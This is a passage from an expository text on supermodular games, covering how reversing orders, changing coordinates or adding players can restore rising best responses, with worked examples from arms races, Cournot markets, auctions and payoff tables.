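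Neary proves that every other network fails by building a game with no pure equilibrium for each network that contains an odd cycle. In a triangle, for example, three neighbours each decide whether to buy a ladder. Not buying gives 0. Buying gives 1.5, minus 2 if the person they prefer to borrow from has a ladder, and minus 1 if the third person has one. Neighbour 1 prefers to borrow from 3, 2 from 1, and 3 from 2. Each buys exactly when their preferred lender does not, because the third person's ladder never changes the decision. If 1 buys, then 2 does not, so 3 does, and so 1 should not. If 1 does not buy, the same reasoning leads back to 1 buying. In larger networks, Neary gives everyone outside the cycle an action that is best whatever the others do, so their choices do not affect the argument.

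The result is about whether a network guarantees a pure equilibrium, so a substitutes game on a triangle may still have one. The quantity game with three producers does, while the game with the ladders does not.

### Strategies with several components

When a strategy has several components, we can treat each one as a point in the network. We also link components of the same strategy, because a player's payoff must be supermodular in them too. Reversing one component flips the sign of its interactions with the player's other components as well as with other players' strategies.

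This explains why we could not repair the example of the shop with one van. A higher rival price makes both home delivery and the market stall more attractive, so those two links are positive. The link between delivery and the stall is negative because both need the van. With one negative link in the cycle, no reversal can make all three links positive. If a higher rival price had made the stall less attractive, the cycle would have had two negative links. Counting "no stall" as the higher option would then have made the shop's payoff supermodular with increasing differences, and its best choice would have moved towards delivery and away from the stall as the rival's price rose.

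### Games that reversal cannot repair

Complements and substitutes often occur together, for example when some firms in a market set prices and others set quantities. If no reversal removes the substitutes, Tarski's theorem does not apply. Kukushkin (2005) notes in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* that the theorem has no counterpart for decreasing functions. For example, the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals 1 below one half and 0 from one half onwards has no fixed point, because it jumps down across the diagonal.

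Equilibrium can still follow from another property, which is that players affect one another equally. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, study players who each choose +1 or −1. Player i receives hᵢxᵢ plus the sum of Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over the other players j. The weight Wᵢⱼ is positive if i wants to match j and negative if i wants to differ, and hᵢ is i's own bias towards +1. If the weights are the same in both directions, so that Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ, consider the function

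P(x) = ½ Σ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢxᵢ,

where the first sum counts each pair twice. When one player switches, P changes by exactly that player's gain. There are finitely many profiles, so P has a maximum, and there nobody can gain by switching. The signs of the weights make no difference. Three people who each want to differ from both of the others form a triangle of negative links, but they have a pure equilibrium in which two choose one action and the third chooses the other.

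Kukushkin extends this idea to numerical strategies. In one example, the owners of neighbouring parking lots choose how much lighting to install. Light from one lot spills into the others and lowers their insurance costs, so an owner whose neighbours install more lighting wants to install less. If the two lots in every pair light each other equally, the game has a pure equilibrium however the lots are arranged. If the number of lighting levels is also finite, owners who switch one at a time to a best response always reach an equilibrium in finitely many switches. The ladder game lacks this balance, because each neighbour cares more about one of the others than that person does about them. More generally, Kukushkin's theorem allows some links to be positive and others negative, provided that each player's best response rises with a single index of the others' strategies and that the two players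 in any pair have the same effect on each other's index. *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games* (2006) also shows that pure equilibria exist in games with such indices, including games where many firms choose quantities and affect one another through total output.

Even without equal effects, a game may have a pure equilibrium if it contains a large group of players who want to match one another. Suppose three friends each want to match the other two. Friend 1 also wants to match an outsider, who wants to differ from friend 1. On their own, friend 1 and the outsider would be playing matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. But if all three friends choose +1 and the outsider chooses −1, friend 1 matches two people and fails to match one, so nobody wants to switch. Vanelli and colleagues show more generally that a game has a pure equilibrium in which the group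 agrees if the group's internal ties outweigh the outside influences on each member, and the remaining players have an equilibrium among themselves once the group agrees on an action. The same holds for a group that splits into two opposing camps, because reversing one camp's strategies turns it into a group that agrees. If outside influences also cannot hold the group in any other split, and best responses among the remaining players can always reach an equilibrium, some sequence of best responses leads from any starting profile to one of these equilibria.

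A weaker goal is a game where each player's best responses either always rise or always fall with the others' strategies. *Characterizing Monotone Games* gives the exact condition under which reversing strategies can achieve this. It must be possible to split the players into two groups so that each player's incentives respond in one direction to the other players in one group and in the opposite direction to those in the other. The link between two players may then be positive for one and negative for the other. In these games, each player still has a highest and a lowest strategy that survive repeated deletion of dominated strategies, but the profiles of highest and lowest strategies need not be equilibria.

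The market where shop 1 sets a quantity and shop 2 sets a price already has this form. Against prices from 0 to 6, shop 1's best quantities run from 6 to 9. Against those quantities, shop 2's best prices run from 4.5 to 5, which narrows shop 1's best quantities to between 8.25 and 8.5. Continuing this way shrinks the ranges to the equilibrium quantity of 8.31 and price of 4.62. Matching pennies also has this form, but there deletion removes no strategies.

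A more radical possibility is to add players. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding games with strategic complements into games with strategic substitutes*, show that any game of complements whose strategies are numbers or lists of numbers fits inside a larger game of substitutes. Removing the extra players from the larger game's pure equilibria gives the pure equilibria of the original game. In the business partnership, we can give each partner a go-between who wants to choose 1 minus that partner's effort. We then make each partner's payoff depend on the other's go-between instead of directly on the other partner, so each partner wants to work less when the other's go-between chooses a higher number. All the links are now negative, and the partners' equilibrium efforts are the same as before.

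Adding players changes the game, so this is not a relabelling. Nor can every game be embedded in a supermodular game this way. A supermodular game has at least one pure equilibrium, and leaving out the extra players would give a pure equilibrium of the original game. The ladder game has no pure equilibrium, so it cannot be embedded.

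## How can measuring a strategy differently restore rising best responses?

A smooth relabelling of single-number strategies can only keep a mixed derivative's sign or flip it. When a strategy has several components, new coordinates can also mix them. For example, we can describe a two-year plan by what a player buys each year or by what it owns each year. The plans and payoffs are the same, but "more in the first year and the same in the second" means a different change of plan in each description. Two components can therefore be substitutes in one description and complements in the other.

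### An arms race measured in investments

In the arms race of Milgrom and Roberts, a lead of d weapons brings a benefit B(d), which rises with the lead but more and more slowly. Building I weapons costs C(I), which rises more and more steeply, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year. Each country fixes its whole plan at the start, so it cannot react to what the other does along the way.

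Suppose the race lasts two years, without discounting. A country that builds I₁ and then I₂ has a stock of I₁ in the first year and (1 − δ)I₁ + I₂ in the second. If the rival's stocks are r₁ and r₂, the country receives

B(I₁ − r₁) − C(I₁) + B((1 − δ)I₁ + I₂ − r₂) − C(I₂).

The mixed derivative in I₁ and I₂ is (1 − δ)B″, where B″ is the second derivative of the benefit at the second-year lead. Since the benefit is concave, B″ is at most zero, so the two investments are substitutes. Weapons left over from the first year make new weapons less valuable in the second year.

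Choosing a different benefit function B would not fix this. The mixed derivative between a country's stock and its rival's stock in the same year is −B″, so a country wants to keep up with its rival only if B is concave. When strategies are measured as investments, supermodularity in a country's own strategy requires B to be convex, while increasing differences with the rival's strategy require it to be concave. Only a linear B satisfies both conditions, and then neither country's choice affects the other's incentives.

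### The same race measured in stocks

Now describe the plan by its stocks, s₁ = I₁ and s₂ = (1 − δ)I₁ + I₂. The payoff becomes

B(s₁ − r₁) − C(s₁) + B(s₂ − r₂) − C(s₂ − (1 − δ)s₁).

The mixed derivative in s₁ and s₂ is (1 − δ)C″, which is never negative because the cost is convex. A country with a larger stock in the first year needs to build fewer weapons to reach any given stock in the second, and an additional weapon costs less when the country is building fewer.

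To see where the new sign comes from, consider what it means to raise s₁ while holding s₂ fixed. The country builds one more weapon in the first year and 1 − δ fewer in the second. If f is the payoff, the new mixed derivative is therefore

∂²f/∂I₁∂I₂ − (1 − δ) ∂²f/∂I₂² = (1 − δ)B″ − (1 − δ)(B″ − C″) = (1 − δ)C″.

Supermodularity does not depend on a payoff's pure second derivatives, but coordinates that mix the components of a strategy bring those derivatives into the mixed ones. Here the benefit's curvature cancels out of the mixed derivatives and the cost's curvature remains. If building weapons had economies of scale, so that C was concave, the stocks in neighbouring years would be substitutes and the new coordinates would not help.

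The argument extends to infinitely many years. Each year's payoff depends only on the country's stocks in that year and the year before, and on the rival's stock in that year. Discounting by a positive factor, summing and taking limits all preserve supermodularity and increasing differences, so the whole game is supermodular in stocks.

For a numerical case, let B(d) = 17d − d²/2, C(I) = I²/2 and δ = 1/2, with investments between 0 and 40 each year. (This benefit would start to fall at a lead of 17, which is larger than any lead in the example.) Setting the two marginal payoffs to zero gives

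2.25s₁ − 0.5s₂ = 17 + r₁ and 2s₂ − 0.5s₁ = 17 + r₂,

so the best stocks are

s₁ = 10 + (8r₁ + 2r₂)/17 and s₂ = 11 + (2r₁ + 9r₂)/17.

The best stocks, s₁ and s₂, both rise with each of the rival's stocks, r₁ and r₂. But the best second-year investment, s₂ − s₁/2, equals 6 + (8r₂ − 2r₁)/17, so it falls when the rival raises r₁ and keeps r₂ the same.

| Rival's stocks | Best stocks | Best investments |
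|---|---|---|
| 0, then 17 | 12, then 20 | 12, then 14 |
| 17, then 17 | 20, then 22 | 20, then 12 |

The second rival plan is higher than the first in stocks, but we cannot rank the two in investments, because the rival builds 0 and 17 under the first and 17 and 8.5 under the second. In this example, if the rival raises one investment and leaves the other alone, both of the country's best investments rise. We have to solve for them to know this, because the payoff fails the test when strategies are measured as investments.

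If both countries start without weapons and repeatedly choose their best responses, each country's stocks in the first and second years rise to (10, 11), (16, 18), (19.6, 22.4) and so on, towards the equilibrium (25.5, 29.75). There each country builds 25.5 weapons in the first year and needs to build only 17 in the second, because half of the first-year weapons survive. As in the infinite race, no other plan survives repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies.

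The deletion step also looks different in stocks than in investments. After the first round, no stocks below (10, 11) survive, so having 4 weapons and then 15 is worse than having 10 and then 15, whatever the rival does. In investments, the same change replaces 4 and 13 with 10 and 10, which is higher in the first year and lower in the second.

### Checking the set of feasible plans

New coordinates change the shape of the strategy set as well as the payoff. The feasible investments form a square, with each investment between 0 and 40. In stocks, s₁ still runs from 0 to 40, but s₂ runs from s₁/2 to s₁/2 + 40, so the square becomes a parallelogram.

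The strip is a sublattice because taking the larger stock in each year from two feasible plans gives a feasible plan, and so does taking the smaller. The plan with the larger first-year stock has at least half that many weapons in the second year, so the larger second-year stock is at least half the larger first-year stock. The same reasoning works for the upper limit and for the smaller stocks. For the infinite race, Milgrom and Roberts check each year's constraint separately and then use the fact that an intersection of complete sublattices is a complete sublattice.

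The strip is a sublattice because its constraints limit a difference, s₂ − s₁/2. A limit on a sum with positive weights generally does not give a sublattice, as the shopkeeper's single hour showed. Whether a treaty that caps the second-year stock at 30 preserves the property depends on the coordinates. In stocks, the cap limits a single component, so the feasible set remains a sublattice, but in investments the cap becomes I₁/2 + I₂ ≤ 30 and the property is lost. Building 40 and then 10 is allowed, and so is building nothing and then 30, but taking the larger investment in each year, 40 and then 30, would leave 50 weapons.

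A change of coordinates can stop a set from being a sublattice. Suppose we count a smaller second-year stock as higher but keep the order of first-year stocks. One plan is to have no weapons in either year, and another is to have 40 in the first year and 60 in the second. Their join is to have 40 in the first year and none in the second. No country can do this, because 20 of the 40 weapons would survive into the second year.

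### Choosing the total instead of one's own output

Reversing strategies cannot turn quantity competition among three or more sellers of the same good into a supermodular game. But for identical firms, Amir and Lambson's *On the Effects of Entry in Cournot Markets* (2000) uses a different substitution that still yields a rising function.

Suppose a firm's rivals together sell y. Instead of choosing its own output q, the firm can choose the market total z = y + q, which determines the price P(z). Its profit is

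(z − y)P(z) − C(z − y),

and the mixed derivative in z and y is

−P′(z) + C″(z − y).

The price falls as the total rises, so −P′ is positive. The whole expression is positive if the cost is linear or convex, or if economies of scale are not too strong. This is because a lower price reduces a firm's revenue in proportion to the units it sells. At a given total, a firm whose rivals sell more sells less itself, so it loses less from pushing the total up and the price down. The condition does not restrict the curvature of demand.

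If the firm can sell between 0 and K units, its feasible totals run from y to y + K, and this interval rises with y. Topkis's monotonicity theorem then implies that the firm's chosen total, z, never falls when the rivals' output, y, rises. The firm's own output, z − y, can fall, but by no more than y rises, so if it jumps as y rises, it jumps up.

Now suppose that n firms have the same costs. When all sell the same amount, the rivals of any one firm sell the fraction (n − 1)/n of the total. So we can take any y, find the total z(y) that a firm would choose against it, and compute

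(n − 1)/n × z(y).

This function rises with y and maps the interval from 0 to (n − 1)K to itself, so it has a fixed point by Tarski's theorem. At a fixed point, a firm facing y chooses a total of ny/(n − 1). It therefore sells y/(n − 1), the average output of its rivals, so it is an equilibrium for every firm to sell that amount.

With three firms, a price of 12 − z and no costs, a firm's profit is (z − y)(12 − z), so its best total is 6 + y/2. Two thirds of this is 4 + y/3, which equals y when y = 6. The total is then 9, each firm sells 3, and the price is 3. Repeatedly replacing y with 4 + y/3 gives 4, 5.33, 5.78, ... from y = 0 and 8, 6.67, 6.22, ... from y = 12. Both sequences approach 6.

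When more firms enter, the fraction (n − 1)/n rises, which raises the same function and its largest and smallest fixed points. Total output therefore rises and the price falls. In the example, adding a fourth firm raises total output from 9 to 9.6 and lowers the price from 3 to 2.4.

Amir and Lambson found that entry can also raise the price when economies of scale are so strong that −P′ + C″ is negative and the chosen total falls with y. Suppose the price is still 12 − z, but producing q units, up to a capacity of 6, costs 9q − 0.75q². Then −P′ + C″ = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and a firm's best output is 6 − 2y, so it cuts two units for every unit its rivals add. In the equilibrium where firms share the market equally, two firms each sell 2 units at a price of 8, while three firms each sell 1.2 units at a price of 8.4. Profit per firm falls from 1 to 0.36. Amir and Lambson proved that entry lowers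 profit per firm whether it raises or lowers the price.

### Why this is not a relabelling

The total z depends on what the rivals sell, so a firm cannot use it to relabel its own strategy. If one firm chose a total of 9 and another chose 10, no outputs could satisfy both. In the arms race, each country's stocks depend only on its own investments, so any pair of plans still describes a possible outcome.

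The substitution gives correct information about one firm's best responses, because y is fixed in that firm's decision and adding it to every option changes nothing. But it does not produce a supermodular game, so we cannot use the theorems about such games. In the example with three firms, the function has a single fixed point and repeated application of it converges, yet deleting dominated strategies leaves every output from 0 to 6, and simultaneous best responses starting from 0 never settle. The function divides the total that one firm would choose equally among all the firms, which no firm does in the game.

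What remains is a largest and a smallest symmetric equilibrium, and predictions about how they move. With smooth costs we can also rule out asymmetric equilibria. At a total z, a firm selling q has marginal profit

P(z) + qP′(z) − C′(q).

If −P′ + C″ is always positive, this falls strictly as q rises, so only one output is consistent with a given total, and all firms must sell the same amount. The argument can fail when there is a fixed cost. The two producers who each paid a fixed cost of 10 had equilibria in which only one of them sold anything.

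### Firms with different costs

When firms have different costs, a single function of y no longer describes all of them, and an equilibrium may not exist. Novshek's *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium* (1984, published 1985) gives an example with two firms that have constant unit costs, about 1.10 for firm A and 0.95 for firm B. The price falls steadily from 2 to 1.01 as total output rises to 0.99. It then falls only to 1 as output rises to 5.26, and after that drops quickly to zero.

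If firm B is alone, it sells 0.52 at a price of 1.48. Firm A's best response is to sell 0.19. Firm B then gains less from a high price, so it raises its output until the total is 5.26 and the price is 1. Firm A cannot cover its costs at that price, so it leaves. Firm B then returns to 0.52, and no pair of outputs ends the cycle.

Both firms satisfy the condition on totals, since the price falls with the total and costs are linear. Two firms like A would have an equilibrium in which each sells 0.30, and two firms like B would have one in which each sells 2.63. Only the mixed pair has no equilibrium, so the argument from totals requires the firms to be identical.

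Novshek proved that an equilibrium exists for any number of non-identical firms if extra output by the others never raises a firm's marginal revenue. The same condition makes a duopoly supermodular when the order on one firm's output is reversed. With more firms, Tarski's theorem does not apply, and the proof instead uses the fact that each firm's profit depends on its rivals only through their total output. The result allows for fixed costs and economies of scale.

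Novshek's proof finds, for each possible total Q, the outputs q that could be a firm's best response if its rivals sold Q − q. It starts with a Q so high that every firm sells nothing, then lowers Q until the firms' outputs add up to Q. Suppose three firms pay 0, 1 and 2 per unit and the price is 12 − Q. Their outputs at a total Q are then 12 − Q, 11 − Q and 10 − Q. These add up to 6 at Q = 9, which is less than Q, and to 9 at Q = 8, which is more than Q. The sum equals Q at 8.25, with outputs of 3.75, 2.75 and 1.75. Fixed costs make some outputs jump as Q falls, and most of the proof deals with showing that the sum does not jump past Q.

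Novshek also showed that the condition is hard to weaken. If it fails at an output that some firm could find optimal, there is a set of firms for which that market has no equilibrium.

Kukushkin (1995) generalized the idea in *A fixed-point theorem for decreasing mappings*. In Vives and Vravosinos's statement of the result for games, each player chooses a number, and their payoff depends only on that number and the sum of the others' numbers. A pure equilibrium exists if best responses never rise with that sum, whichever best response a player picks, and limits of best responses are also best responses. The equilibrium is unique if every best response also falls by less than one for one. When firms choose outputs, the equilibrium is then unique because a higher total goes with lower output from every firm that is selling, so the outputs can add up to the total at only one level. The total-output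 substitution is a way to check how steeply best responses fall.

### Changing the order on private information

When players have private information, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing a player might know. Milgrom and Roberts report Vives's result that adding uncertainty and private information about the payoffs to a family of supermodular games gives another supermodular game. The arms race therefore remains supermodular if each country alone knows how much its weapons cost.

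A strategy that is a rule can sometimes be described by a single number. In Shavell's model of pretrial negotiation, a plaintiff who knows the likely damages decides whether to reveal them, and the defendant makes an offer to plaintiffs who stay silent. Milgrom and Roberts measure the plaintiff's rule by the highest damages at which the plaintiff stays silent. A higher offer makes silence more attractive, and a higher cutoff makes a high offer more worthwhile to the defendant, because the offer is then more likely to prevent a lawsuit. The game is therefore supermodular in the offer and the cutoff.

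Many auctions are not supermodular. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, a bidder may bid more against a slightly more aggressive rival, but bid less against a much more aggressive one, winning rarely but paying less when it wins. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, therefore looks for a different kind of monotonicity, in which a bidder bids more when its own information is more favourable. Whether this holds depends on how we order the information.

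One example is an auction of several identical items in which all winners pay the same price, the highest losing bid. One bidder wants two items and submits a bid for each. A high second bid wins both items at 30 each. A low second bid wins only one, and the price is then 30 or 8 with equal probability. The bidder is risk averse, with utility equal to the square root of its gain.

| Value of first item | Value of second item | Utility from high second bid | Average utility from low second bid |
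|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 4.47 | 4.41 |
| 120 | 40 | 10 | 10.03 |

When the first item is worth more, the bidder switches to the low second bid, because it now gains enough from the first item to risk losing the second for a chance at a lower price. Best bids can therefore fall as values rise, where one pair of values is higher than another if both components are at least as high. McAdams found an auction of this type with risk-averse bidders in which the only pure equilibria with bids that rise with values in this order are trivial ones, where one bidder bids very high and the rest bid zero.

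Reny keeps the usual order on bids and changes the order on values. Suppose the two values rise by Δ₁ and Δ₂. A bidder who wins both items gains Δ₁ + Δ₂ more, and a bidder who wins one gains Δ₁ more. If u′ is the marginal utility of money, the utility of winning both rises by at least (Δ₁ + Δ₂) times u′ at the best possible outcome. The utility of winning one rises by at most Δ₁ times u′ at the worst possible outcome. Winning both therefore becomes relatively more attractive whenever

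Δ₂ ≥ αΔ₁, where α = u′(worst)/u′(best) − 1.

Reny counts a pair of values as higher if the first value is at least as high and the second has risen by at least α times as much as the first. For example, if money is worth 1.5 times as much at the worst outcome as at the best, then α = 0.5, so moving from (40, 40) to (60, 50) counts as a rise but moving to (60, 45) does not. For a risk-neutral bidder, α is 0 and this is the ordinary order.

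We can also describe this as a change of coordinates from t₁ and t₂ to x₁ = t₁ and x₂ = t₂ − αt₁, with the new pairs compared component by component. The step from stocks to investments in the arms race has the same form, since I₂ = s₂ − (1 − δ)s₁. Here too the new coordinates change the shape of a set, because the possible information no longer forms a box. McAdams's earlier existence theorem requires a box, but Reny's theorem allows other shapes.

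With this order, Reny proved that if bidders' information is independent and bids come from a finite list, the auction has a pure equilibrium in which bids rise with values. When each bidder's values depend only on its own information, the result also holds if bids can be any non-negative numbers.

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem that requires each bidder's set of best rules that rise with information to be contractible, meaning that we can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving the set. Tarski's theorem doesn't apply because a bidder's best bids need not rise with the other bidders' strategies. In the simplest case, where information is a single number, we can take any rule in the set and switch to the largest one when the information is above a cutoff. The combined rule still rises and is still best for almost every piece of information. Gradually lowering the cutoff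 turns any rule in the set into the largest one. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't establish a largest or smallest equilibrium or any bounds on other play.

If winners pay their own bids, the new order on values is not enough. A bidder's bids for the first and second items may not be complements, because raising the second bid can remove a reason for raising the first. Reny proved directly that, if a bidder's risk aversion does not depend on its wealth, taking the larger of two best bids for each item still gives a best bid when values rise.

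Reny applies the same idea to firms that set prices and privately know both their unit cost and something about demand. A higher cost always gives a firm a reason to charge more, but its information about demand may raise or lower its price. Reny therefore ranks one cost and demand signal above another only if the demand signal is no lower and the cost is enough higher to outweigh any effect of the demand signal on the price. In the resulting pure equilibrium, each firm's price rises with its cost but may rise or fall with its demand signal.

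## Is there a method for finding the right coordinates?

The stocks in the arms race, the reversed output in the duopoly and the new order on bidders' values all came from someone noticing a change that worked. For smooth optimisation problems, *Monotone Comparative Statics: Geometric Approach* (Strulovici and Weber, 2008) gives a procedure instead. It finds new coordinates for the parameters, the quantities the decision-maker does not control. In a game, a player's parameters include the rivals' strategies, which makes the procedure harder to apply. For games with finitely many strategies, a different method sorts payoff tables.

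### Following the direction in which the optimum rises

A decision-maker chooses a list of numbers x to maximise f(x, t), where t is a list of parameters. Suppose that f has continuous second derivatives and that there is always a unique optimum x(t) away from the edges of the feasible set. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of f in the components of x, and K the matrix of mixed derivatives between x and t. If H is invertible, differentiating the first-order conditions gives the rates at which the optimum responds to the parameters:

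response matrix = −H⁻¹K.

This extends the slope formula for a single best response to several variables. If the parameters move in direction v, the optimum moves at the rate −H⁻¹Kv. The procedure is to find, at every point t, a direction v in which no component of the optimum falls.

Suppose the payoff is −(x₁ − t₁ + t₂)² − (x₂ + t₁ − 3t₂)², so that the optimum is

x₁ = t₁ − t₂ and x₂ = −t₁ + 3t₂.

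| Direction (v₁, v₂) | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 3 | −1 |

Raising either parameter alone lowers one component of the optimum. But neither component falls when the parameters move in a direction (v₁, v₂) with v₂ ≤ v₁ ≤ 3v₂, and both rise equally in the direction (2, 1).

If the chosen directions vary smoothly with t, we can follow them from any starting point and trace a path through the parameters along which the optimum never falls. Paths from different starting points either coincide or never meet, so we can describe a point t by its path and its position along that path. We measure the position from a starting line that crosses the paths, or from a surface if there are more than two parameters.

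Strulovici and Weber prove that such coordinates always exist near any given point. They exist on a whole region if some smooth surface crosses every path in the region exactly once. (The surface must also have a simple shape, meaning that we can flatten it smoothly onto a convex open set.)

In the example, the paths are straight lines in the direction (2, 1). If we start them from the line through the origin at right angles to that direction, then t = s₁(2, 1) + s₂(1, −2), and the optimum is

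x₁ = s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − 7s₂.

Both components increase with s₁, but increasing s₂ raises one and lowers the other. The general theorem guarantees monotonicity only in the distance along the path, not in the coordinates that identify the path.

Sometimes, as in the example, the same directions work at every point, so we can use two of them as axes. With t = s₁(3, 1) + s₂(1, 1), the optimum becomes x₁ = 2s₁ and x₂ = 2s₂, so neither component falls when s₁ or s₂ rises. Here we learn nothing new, because s₁ and s₂ are the optimum divided by two. The procedure is useful when we do not have a formula for the optimum.

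### How much we need to know about the optimum

Without a formula for the optimum, we may still know a set that contains it, such as the points that satisfy the first-order and second-order conditions. A direction v is then usable if the response −H⁻¹Kv has no negative entry at any point of this set. Strulovici and Weber's *Generalized monotonicity analysis* (2010) proves that the usable directions form a convex cone, so adding two of them gives another. A smaller set of possible optima gives a cone at least as large.

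Suppose we know the example's response matrix except for the effect of t₂ on x₂. If this effect lies between 2 and 4, the usable directions are those with v₂ ≤ v₁ ≤ 2v₂, which still include (2, 1). If it could be as low as 1/2, we would need both v₁ ≥ v₂ and v₁ ≤ v₂/2 with v₂ positive, so no direction works for every possible value. There may be a direction that raises both components for the true value, but we do not know enough to identify it. We could gather more information or settle for a direction that raises only one component.

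If f is supermodular in x, −H⁻¹ has no negative entries at the optimum, so we do not need to invert H. We only have to find a direction that does not lower the marginal payoff of any component.

One of Strulovici and Weber's examples shows that finding suitable coordinates can take little information. A firm sends the same quantity to each of several customers along a line, and also chooses where to put its distribution centre. Delivery costs rise with the square of the distance from the centre. Moving one customer can raise or lower the optimal quantity. But suppose two customers move equally far towards each other, from 0 and 10 to 2 and 8. The sum of their squared distances from the centre falls by 32 wherever the centre is, so the optimal quantity rises. The new parameters are the customers' midpoint and the distance between them.

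The new parameter may also be a total, such as the combined output of a firm's rivals. The 2010 paper proves that if the optimum is unique, varies continuously, and never falls when the sum of the parameters rises, then it depends only on that sum. If two points have the same sum and the first is raised slightly, the optimum there is at least as high as at the second. By continuity, this remains true as the increase shrinks to zero. The same argument with the points swapped shows that the two optima are equal.

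### A game that is not supermodular

The 2010 paper also applies the procedure to equilibria. The players' first-order conditions replace the single decision-maker's, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

In their game, two firms enter a joint venture. Firm i chooses an investment qᵢ and a product position zᵢ, and has a preferred position tᵢ that it cannot change. Its payoff is its investment times a rate of return, minus a convex cost of investing. The rate of return depends on both firms' positions and on tᵢ. Each firm wants a higher position when the other firm's position is higher, or when its own preferred position is higher. But a higher position can raise or lower the rate of return, so the payoff is not supermodular in the firm's own two choices.

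For example, suppose the rate of return is 10 − (zᵢ − tᵢ)² − (zᵢ − zⱼ)² and the cost is qᵢ²/2. Each firm then invests an amount equal to its rate of return and places its product halfway between its preferred position and the other firm's product. If D is the distance between the two preferred positions, each firm invests 10 − 2D²/9 in equilibrium, as long as this is positive.

| Preferred positions | Product positions | Investment by each firm |
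|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 4 and 2 | 2 |
| 4.5 and 1.5 | 3.5 and 2.5 | 8 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 10 |

Raising t₁ increases investment when t₁ is below t₂ and reduces it when t₁ is above t₂. Investment is therefore not monotone in either preferred position, but it always rises as the two positions move closer together.

Strulovici and Weber prove a general version that doesn't require specific formulas for the returns. They assume that each firm's own position affects its marginal return more than the other firm's position does, and that wider disagreement lowers returns. Both investments then rise if the preferred positions move towards each other in a particular ratio, which depends on how strongly each firm's position responds to its preference. The ratio is one to one when both firms have the same quadratic cost of leaving their preferred positions.

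This result predicts how an equilibrium moves when conditions change, but it does not make the game supermodular. It doesn't imply that an equilibrium exists, that there is a largest one, or that repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leads towards it. Those conclusions require new coordinates for the strategies themselves.

### When the parameter is another player's strategy

For player 1, player 2's strategy is a parameter, so we could try using it as the parameter in the procedure. Strulovici and Weber suggested this in 2008 but did not develop it. One obstacle is that the procedure ranks two strategies only if they lie on the same path. Strategies on different paths therefore have no join, so the strategy set is not a lattice under this order.

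Another obstacle is that a new order on player 2's strategies affects both players' best responses. Under that order, player 1's best response must rise with player 2's strategy, and player 2's best response must rise with player 1's strategy.

Suppose player 1's payoff is as in the example, where t is player 2's strategy, and player 2 wants to copy player 1, so its best response is t = x. If we measure player 2's strategy by s₁ = (t₁ − t₂)/2 and s₂ = (3t₂ − t₁)/2, player 1's best response rises with s₁ and s₂. But player 2's best response now has s₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/2, which falls when x₂ rises.

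A different set of coordinates works for both players. Each player's strategy can be written as a(1, 0.41) + b(−0.41, 1), with the decimals rounded. Player 1's best response multiplies player 2's a by about 0.59 and its b by about 3.41, while player 2's best response copies player 1's a and b. Each player's best response therefore rises when the other player's a or b rises. The vectors (1, 0.41) and (−0.41, 1) are eigenvectors of player 1's response matrix, meaning that the matrix scales them without turning them.

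Now suppose player 2 wants to do the opposite of player 1, so that its best response is t = −x. Each player's problem is easy to repair by itself. The coordinates s₁ and s₂ make player 1's best response rise, and an order reversal does the same for player 2. But no smooth coordinates work for both. To see this, start with any strategy t of player 2, let player 1 respond, and let player 2 respond to that. The round trip takes (t₁, t₂) to

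(−t₁ + t₂, t₁ − 3t₂).

If both best responses rose in some coordinates, the matrix of this round trip would have no negative entries in those coordinates, so its diagonal entries would add up to at least 0. Here they add up to −1 − 3 = −4, and a linear change of coordinates never alters that sum, so no linear change can make both best responses rise. Curved coordinates do not help either, because they are approximately linear near the equilibrium, where every strategy is 0.

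When each strategy is a single number, this test reduces to the condition for reversals, which requires that the link between the two players not be positive for one and negative for the other. This argument doesn't rule out orders that no smooth coordinates describe, which Echenique's existence results allow.

### Sorting payoff tables

In a finite two-player game, the question is whether the rows and columns can be ordered so that both players' payoff tables have increasing differences.

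Suppose player 1 chooses one of three machines, A, B and C, and player 2 chooses one of K, L and M. The machines have no obvious order. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 6, 4 | 1, 1 |
| B | 4, 4 | 2, 1 | 5, 6 |
| C | 5, 4 | 5, 2 | 4, 3 |

Increasing differences fail when the strategies are in alphabetical order, because player 1's gain from switching from A to B is 1 against K, −4 against L and 4 against M.

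There are 36 ways to order the rows and columns of this table, and more than 13 trillion if each player has ten strategies, but we do not have to try them all. We can add the two players' payoffs in each cell and look for an order that works for the sum. If any order works for both players, every order that works for the sum also works for both.

To prove this, take any two rows and two columns, and define their interaction as the change in the gain from moving up a row when we move up a column. Suppose one order makes every interaction non-negative in both players' tables. Any other order either leaves a given interaction unchanged or reverses its sign. If it reverses the sign, and the new order also makes every interaction non-negative in the sum of the two tables, then the sum's interaction is both at least 0 and at most 0, so it is 0. Since the two players' interactions are non-negative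 and add up to 0, both are 0, and they stay 0 in the new order.

We therefore need to sort only one table. In our example, the sums are:

| | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 7 |

If L is higher than K, the difference between the L and K columns must not fall as we move up the rows. This difference is 4 in row A, −5 in row B and −2 in row C, so the order of the rows must be B, C, A. The difference between rows A and B is then −2 in column K, 7 in column L and −9 in column M, so the order of the columns must be M, K, L. If L is lower than K, we get the same two orders reversed. The reordered game is:

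| | M | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5, 6 | 4, 4 | 2, 1 |
| C | 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 2 |
| A | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |

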